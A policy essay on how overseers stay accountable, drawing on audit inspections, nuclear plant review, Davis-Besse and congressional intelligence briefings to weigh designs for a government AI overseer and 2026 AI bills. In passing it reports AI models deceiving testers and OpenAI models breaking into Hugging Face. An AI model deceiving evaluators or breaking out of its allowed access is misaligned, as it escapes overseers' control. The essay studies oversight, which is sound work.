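In August 2026 the board published inspection results so good that George Kramer, who spent 12 years in its legal office, doubted them. According to his CLS Blue Sky Blog article, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024, and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% in two years.

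Kramer calculates that the four firms' improvement in 2025 had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being a random fluctuation. If the earlier trend had continued, the deficiency rate would have been between 14% and 17%. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, the reports would then have shown roughly 15 to 23 more deficient audits than they did.

The firms may really have improved, since their results were already getting better. The board may also have chosen easier audits to inspect, which Kramer's calculation can't rule out. But there are reasons to suspect leniency. The SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The year before, the board explained the firms' improvement in a staff study, but this time it gave no explanation. It also dated all four of the previous year's reports the same day, while the dates on the new ones span nine weeks, with Ernst & Young's last.

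Firms see a draft of their report and have 30 days to dispute it with the board. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation for the dates is that one or more firms persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed. The board's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young. Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about their former firm, but doesn't claim that any of them intervened. Kramer admits that this is speculation about a secret process.

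The board could answer much of this without naming any client by publishing how many findings its staff drafted for each firm and how many of those it removed. Readers would then know whether the improvement came from the inspectors or from their superiors. An AI overseer could publish the same two numbers. Testers might draft fewer findings if they expected the count to embarrass their bosses, but the numbers would still be hard to manipulate without the staff noticing.

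Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* says the new board plans to examine firms' overall systems of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits. This could be a better way to find the causes of bad work, but the law keeps criticisms of those systems secret for at least 12 months. Unless the board also changes its reports, the public may lose most of Part I, which covers particular audits, and have to wait for Part II, which covers quality control.

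### Nuclear power's public and private inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has at least one resident inspector at every operating nuclear power plant. It publishes its inspection reports, apart from sensitive security details, and doesn't give plants a year to keep its criticisms secret. Since 2000 it has also published quarterly indicators for each plant, such as how often the reactor shut down unexpectedly. It rates indicators and inspection findings by colour, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red. Plants with worse colours get more inspections.

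The industry reviews its own plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which power companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, evaluate each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the evaluations or the grades, but the companies' chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

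In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why competitors would agree to this. After Three Mile Island, power companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant, so each had a reason to care about the worst operator. But Rees shows that pressure from other companies sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Its criticism helped force out the company's leaders only after the NRC closed the plant in March 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peach Bottom suggests that private review works better when a public overseer can shut a plant down.

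NRC inspectors can read INPO's evaluation of a plant. They often note in their published reports that they did so, and whether the evaluation raised any significant safety issue that needed more work. The public learns that a government inspector has seen the private review, but not what it contains. CAISI could include a similar one-sentence note in its reports when it relies on tests by a developer or an outside assessor.

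### Critical Mass and the argument over volunteered reports

INPO also analyses accidents and near misses, partly from frank interviews with plant workers. It gave these analyses to the NRC on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, requested them under FOIA. The full D.C. Circuit ruled in 1992, by seven votes to four, that the NRC could withhold them.

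INPO and the NRC argued that workers would say less if their accounts might reach newspapers or injured people's lawyers, and that the NRC would then learn less about hazards. Critical Mass replied that the NRC could demand the reports. The group warned that if companies could keep information secret by volunteering it, companies and agencies would have a reason to treat information as voluntary even when the agency could have demanded it.

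Judge James Buckley, writing for the majority, answered that FOIA doesn't require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. That reading of the statute is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the danger. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, wrote in dissent that judges would no longer check independently whether a company's habit of secrecy was reasonable. The Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision later extended similar protection to information that companies must submit.

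The argument about workers' candour seems stronger for nuclear plants than for audit firms' quality controls. An audit firm's managers already know how they run the firm, but the operator who nearly turned the wrong valve may be the only person who knows how close a plant came to an accident. AI developers have similar near misses. For example, an engineer might notice that monitoring was off during a risky test. Still, if INPO warned the NRC about a hazard and the NRC did nothing, the ruling would make it very hard for outsiders to find out.

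### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick still contained the high-pressure cooling water there. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and had to rely on its emergency systems.

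The public review had given almost no warning, since the NRC's published indicators and findings for Davis-Besse were green. The private review didn't prevent the damage either, although INPO evaluated plants about every two years and the leak had gone on for longer than that. INPO keeps its evaluations secret, so outsiders can't tell whether its inspections missed the leak or whether the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, ignored a warning because the grades and the meetings of chief executives put too little pressure on the company. After the discovery, INPO urged other plants to examine their own attitudes to safety.

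Rust had clogged filters in the reactor building so fast that staff had to replace them every few days. During a shutdown in 2000, workers photographed rust-coloured acid deposits on the lid. The NRC's inspector general later found that inspectors at the plant had access to a report with one of these photographs, but nobody at the agency acted on it.

In August 2001 the NRC asked plants like Davis-Besse to check for cracked nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31, but their managers accepted a compromise that let it run until February 16, 2002. The NRC didn't set out its full reasons in writing until December 2002, nine months after workers had found the hole.

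Three inquiries examined the NRC's part in this. The agency's own task force concluded in September 2002 that the damage could have been prevented, and that both the NRC and the industry had failed to follow up on similar problems elsewhere. In December its inspector general found that the NRC had let the plant keep running largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the inspector general's conclusions. In 2004 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that the NRC's inspections and ratings had produced inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant.

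In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about past inspections of the lid. The green ratings therefore resulted partly from deception and partly from careless inspection. The delayed shutdown looks more like deference to a company, which is closer to capture. But it was one decision, and Carpenter and Moss would want evidence of a repeated shift in FirstEnergy's favour and of how the company caused it.

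Publishing inspection reports didn't help the public here, because the NRC's own staff believed the ratings it published. The most revealing document was an unsigned order to close the plant, which NRC staff had drafted. If people living nearby had known about it in December 2001, they could have asked why managers had changed their minds.

### What each design would require of an AI overseer

Keeping findings secret for a limited time is best suited to criticisms of how a developer works, such as a habit of cutting tests short before a launch. A secret review that runs alongside public inspection is better for near misses that workers would otherwise hide.

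| What the AI overseer would need | Secrecy that expires | Secret review beside a public one |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | To publish a criticism without the developer's consent | To inspect models itself and publish what it finds |
| Staff | Enough people to test each repair before the deadline | Enough people to avoid relying on the private reviewer |
| Help from others | Someone independent to check that it isn't accepting weak repairs | A private reviewer with access to every leading developer |
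| Public record | How many criticisms are open, when each deadline falls and any extensions | Its own findings, and whether it read the private review and acted on it |

Twelve months would be too long for AI, because a developer could replace the criticised model before the deadline. Ninety days might be enough for most repairs. Retiring a model should not cancel the criticism of it, because a developer could then avoid publication while repeating the mistake in the next version. Details that would still help an attacker should stay secret after the deadline.

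The nuclear arrangement would be harder to copy. Most American power companies had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so their engineers could inspect each other's plants without exposing trade secrets to a rival. AI developers compete directly, and a modest accident at one might send customers to another. An accident would hurt all of them only if it were bad enough to bring restrictions on all of them. Independent assessors such as METR could do the private reviews without showing one developer's secrets to another, but they would need access to every leading developer, which developers can currently refuse. CAISI would also have to publish its own results for named American models, because private reviews alone would leave outsiders with nothing to compare.

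Neither design would have revealed the draft order at Davis-Besse while it still mattered. An AI overseer could be required to disclose, within perhaps 60 days, that its leaders had rejected a staff proposal to restrict a model, and to give their reasons. Staff might then put fewer proposals in writing. The overseer could reduce that risk by leaving staff names out of the disclosure and requiring a written recommendation for every model it tests.

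## Briefing legislators in secret: the intelligence committees and the plans for AI

NRC officials could have told a few members of Congress about the unsigned order to close Davis-Besse without publishing it. When American officials won't make a finding public, the usual compromise is to brief elected representatives in secret and let them judge the agency for the public. Legislators can demand an explanation and cut the agency's budget if they dislike it, so in theory a secret briefing provides real accountability. American intelligence agencies have worked under this arrangement for about fifty years, and an AI overseer that briefed Congress in secret would be in the same position.

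### How Congress hears secrets

The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House in 1977, after investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans and plotted to kill foreign leaders. The law requires the president to keep both committees, which together have about 40 members, "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight" about a covert action. The eight are the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority-party member of each intelligence committee. Presidents have also briefed some or all of this group on secrets other than covert actions.

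| Channel | Who hears or reads the secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Committee briefing | The committee's members and cleared staff | Officials choose what to cover |
| Gang of Eight | Eight leaders, usually without staff | They have nobody to consult |
| Classified annex to a report or bill | Members who go to a secure room to read it | Many never go |
| Inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog | The agency's head and Congress, often with a public version | The president can dismiss the inspector general |
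| Government Accountability Office | The committee that asked, usually with a public version | It can't sue for records that the president designates as foreign intelligence |

A member who learns something troubling can question officials, hold up money or nominations, and propose a new law, but can't tell voters, reporters, outside experts or most staff. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. But a chamber can still expel a member for revealing secrets, or take away a committee seat. The Senate's intelligence committee can vote to release a secret, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. The Senate is not known to have ever overruled a president this way.

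### What members knew about the telephone records

In 2001 the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed the phone numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what anybody said. President George W. Bush authorised the collection himself and told only a few congressional leaders. In 2006 a secret surveillance court approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Officials argued that all the call records were relevant because a few might prove useful, an interpretation that someone who read only the statute would hardly have guessed.

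Congress had to renew Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Before the first vote, the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees a short classified paper describing the programme, and both committees invited their colleagues to read it in a secure room. The department sent an updated paper in February 2011. The Senate committee again invited senators to read it, but the House committee did not invite House members, as Representative Justin Amash revealed in August 2013. Dozens of House members first elected in November 2010 therefore voted on the law without receiving either paper. The committee's spokeswoman replied that members had been able to attend briefings.

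Members wouldn't have learned much from reading the paper. In early 2009 the surveillance court had learned that the NSA was checking new call records every day against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard. The paper described such failures only in general terms, as technical problems and human error. The intelligence and judiciary committees received fuller documents, but most members of Congress served on neither.

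### Wyden's question

Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, knew about the programme and thought the public should too. He warned the Senate in May 2011 that when Americans learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry", but he couldn't explain why.

At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, and when Wyden pressed him, added "not wittingly". Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question the day before, and after the hearing it gave him a chance to correct his answer. He didn't correct it publicly until after June 5, when the *Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Clapper first said he had given the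 "least untruthful" answer he could. He later wrote to the committee that the answer was "clearly erroneous" and that he hadn't been thinking of Section 215. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since the first implies he understood what Wyden was asking about.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members hold clearances, then spent about seven months studying the programme. It reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 didn't authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The two dissenters thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and the board's measure of the programme's value was too narrow. Congress banned this bulk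 collection in 2015.

The board rejected government lawyers' argument that Congress had approved the secret interpretation by renewing the law after members had a chance to read about it. An AI overseer could similarly claim that Congress had accepted its lenient tests because a few members heard about them and did nothing.

The briefing rules caused some of these failures, but legislators could have prevented others.

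| Failure | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New House members never received the 2011 paper | Legislators | The House committee could have repeated its 2010 invitation |
| Members couldn't ask an outside lawyer what "relevant" meant | Briefing rules | Outside lawyers had no clearance to discuss the programme |
| Clapper's answer stood for almost three months | Both | Secrecy stopped members from giving the true answer, but the committee could have demanded a correction or voted to release the facts |
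| The public couldn't read the court's interpretation | Both | The government kept it secret, and in December 2012 senators voted 54 to 37 against pressing for summaries of major rulings |
| Fewer than half of senators attended a briefing after the leak | Legislators | Only 47 of 100 went, on a day when many were leaving town |

### The CIA detention report

The Senate committee achieved more when it investigated the CIA's secret prisons. At first the CIA briefed only the committee's leaders about its brutal interrogations. The other members learned of them on September 6, 2006, hours before Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons. In December 2007 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Committee staff read cables describing the same sessions, and their findings led the committee to vote 14 to 1 in March 2009 for a full investigation.

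Staff reviewed more than six million pages and compared what the CIA had told Congress with what its officers had told one another. They checked 20 of the CIA's best-known claims of success and found every one wrong in some basic respect. The CIA had told Congress it had held fewer than 100 people, but its records showed at least 119. The committee finished a classified report of more than 6,700 pages and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014.

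Dianne Feinstein chaired the committee for most of this investigation, and she also defended the telephone programme. Under her, the committee was far tougher on the CIA than on the NSA, so legislators' timidity can't be the whole explanation. In the CIA case, staff had the agency's internal messages and five years to read them. On the phone records, most members had a short paper written by the officials who wanted the law renewed. The CIA's prisons had also been public knowledge since 2006, and President Obama had ordered them closed, which made them easier to investigate.

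The committee had to fight over access and publication. Its staff used computers in a building the CIA controlled, and the agency's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly searched the committee's part of the system. The CIA also led the review of what to remove from the summary. In August 2014 the White House returned a version with about 15% blacked out, and Feinstein refused to publish it because the cuts hid facts that supported the findings. After four months of argument, about 7% was still blacked out.

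Much of that argument was about pseudonyms. The committee had given each CIA officer one so that readers could follow the same person throughout, but the CIA said that even these could expose people, and it removed most of them. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether an officer who made one bad decision went on to make others. A report on AI testing would have the same problem if it called every company "a developer". Calling the same company "Developer B" in each year's report would reveal repeated failures, but there are so few companies that readers might guess which one it was.

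Republican members and the CIA objected that the committee's staff hadn't interviewed the officers involved. The full report is still classified, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it belongs to Congress and so isn't subject to FOIA. If a committee investigated CAISI, its findings could be harder for outsiders to get than CAISI's own files.

### What the federal AI bills would tell Congress

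Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, contains the clearest duty to report to legislators. It would require the Energy Department to test models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that refused to take part couldn't release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

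The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up the programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including a summary of test results, so the first plan might cover nine months of testing or less. The secretary would update the plan at least once a year until the programme ended after seven years. Each company would get a formal report on its own tests, but the bill doesn't entitle Congress to see those reports. Legislators might learn that deception by AI models was becoming more common without learning that a particular company's model had failed badly.

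The bill calls for classified testing, and even the independent assessments would be classified. It doesn't require a public version of the plan. The secretary would also recommend whether the government needed more money or a new agency for this work, so Congress would rely on the department's account of a programme the department might want to expand.

It isn't clear how far the bill applies to models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper read it as having no means of enforcement for such models. The daily fine does apply to developers that refuse to participate, whether or not they release anything. But the bill defines a developer as someone who builds a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a company could argue that a purely internal model isn't built for that use.

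Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). By then three other senators were negotiating a different bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. An Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of their motivation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse).

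The senators' bill would require developers to design models to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe releases, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) explained that the commerce secretary might be able to ask companies for proof that they were taking reasonable precautions. The senators were still arguing over who would run the tests.

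A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, but nobody would have the same incentive to sue over a model that officials had wrongly cleared. Reports to Congress could fill that gap if they covered cleared models as well as blocked ones. But the negotiators had published no bill text when the talks stalled. Cruz explained that the parties had no agreement on the bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

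Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for developers. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill. Under these measures, the public would learn more about companies than about the officials who oversee them.

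Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework in October 2026 that would have NIST write standards and have government and private testers check models continuously. Developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report incidents, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cantwell has also co-sponsored a narrower bill that would write CAISI into law but keep its testing standards voluntary.

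### Amodei's outline and the developers' plans

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation, which he called an early outline: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the industry's pace (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The fullest news account, Stanton's (2026) *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents, and key sensitive information would go to "independent evaluators and/or regulators". In that account, Congress writes the rules but isn't among the recipients of the sensitive information.

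Amodei would let the government block a model, but only through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Requiring such a process is a sensible response to the June export order against Anthropic, but it would guard against lenient officials only if someone outside the agency also read their reasons for clearing a model.

| Plan | Who reports | To whom | How often | Is a public version required? |
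|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy secretary | Congress | Within 360 days, then at least yearly | No |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Developers | Commerce secretary | Possibly on request | Undecided |
| Cantwell's framework | Developers | The public, for risks and safeguards | Undecided | Yes, for risks and safeguards |
| Amodei's outline | Developers | Evaluators, regulators or both, for sensitive information | Risk assessment with each new model; incidents as they occur | Not for sensitive information |

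Of these four plans, only Hawley and Blumenthal's calls for the overseer to report to legislators. California's law at least requires its emergency office to publish a yearly count of incidents.

Developers have offered other plans. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) would require companies to publish test summaries and regular risk reports, and to hire at least one independent evaluator. OpenAI proposed making CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the duties in OpenAI's plan have to be carried out in sequence and depend on prerequisites the plan doesn't state. For instance, a briefing comparing five companies would mislead members unless somebody had first made the companies' tests comparable.

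The politics may soon change, because Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. One expert told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation, while another thought Republicans might now cooperate.

### Who would understand the briefing

Suppose an overseer tells a committee in secret that a model completed a simulated bank break-in on 5% of its attempts. A criminal could keep trying, and if the attempts were independent, 20 of them would give about a 64% chance of at least one success. A member who has never run such a test may find the 5% figure reassuring and not think to ask how many attempts an attacker could make, or whether the testers had removed the safeguards.

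Often the only experts at a secret briefing work for the agency. In 2010 the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies offered to answer members' questions about the phone records paper, and members who read it had few other sources of advice. Congress had closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In a September letter to Senate leaders, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do".

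Giving committees their own technical advisers with security clearances would help. The Senate intelligence committee set a precedent in the late 1990s with a panel of outside technical experts, who warned that the NSA was falling behind new technology. The Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team in 2019. Since 2021, each senator has been able to give one personal aide access to the most sensitive intelligence.

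A rough calculation shows how much advisers might add. Suppose each member briefed has a 5% chance of noticing that a test was inadequate and pursuing it. The chance that at least one member does so is about 34% if eight are briefed and about 87% if 40 are. If advisers raised each member's chance to 20%, briefing eight members would give a chance of about 83%, nearly as high as briefing 40 without advisers, and fewer people could leak the secret. These three group estimates are probably too high, because members who hear the same officials give the same answers will tend to miss the same things.

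Good advisers may be hard to find because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or hope to. A committee could recruit from universities and independent assessors, publish the advisers' financial ties, and bar them from joining a company whose files they have recently read.

The briefing may also go to the wrong committee. The NSA runs the classified tests under the June executive order, so the intelligence committees would naturally be briefed on those. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which Cruz's committee oversees. Each committee might therefore see only part of the government's work on the same model. Solender reported that Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. That committee could hear from both agencies if its rules gave it the right to see classified documents.

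### Legislators with their own reasons to stay quiet

Members of Congress may depend on the industry as much as an overseer does. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026. Companies also supply members with ideas and draft rules. In October, *Politico* obtained a confidential Anthropic proposal that would let the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A company spokesperson called the proposal's contents sensible policies. Voters can't judge advice given in private, though the policies may well be sensible and members with few technical staff have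 reason to welcome the help.

When a committee learns of a bad test result and does nothing, the public can't tell whether its members were satisfied, confused or protecting a donor. Committees could publish the date of each AI briefing, the agency that gave it and the members who attended. Giving the senior opposition member the same right to documents and advisers as the chair would make it harder for one party to hide a finding, although both parties take money from the industry.

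The law could also require a public version of every classified report. The 2015 law that ended bulk collection of phone records made the intelligence agencies publish yearly figures on the smaller programme that replaced it. These showed that the number of call records collected rose from about 151 million in 2016 to 534 million in 2017, although the number of targets barely changed. Reporters and privacy groups could question the increase without knowing who the targets were. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the records collected since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. The agency's own analysts had found the problem, but the published figures had given outsiders a reason to examine the programme.

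An AI overseer could publish similar yearly figures about its tests, but its officials would still write both the secret and public versions of the report, and could make the public one sound better. An inspector general who had read both could state publicly whether the public version was fair. The inspector general would need more protection than current law provides. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.
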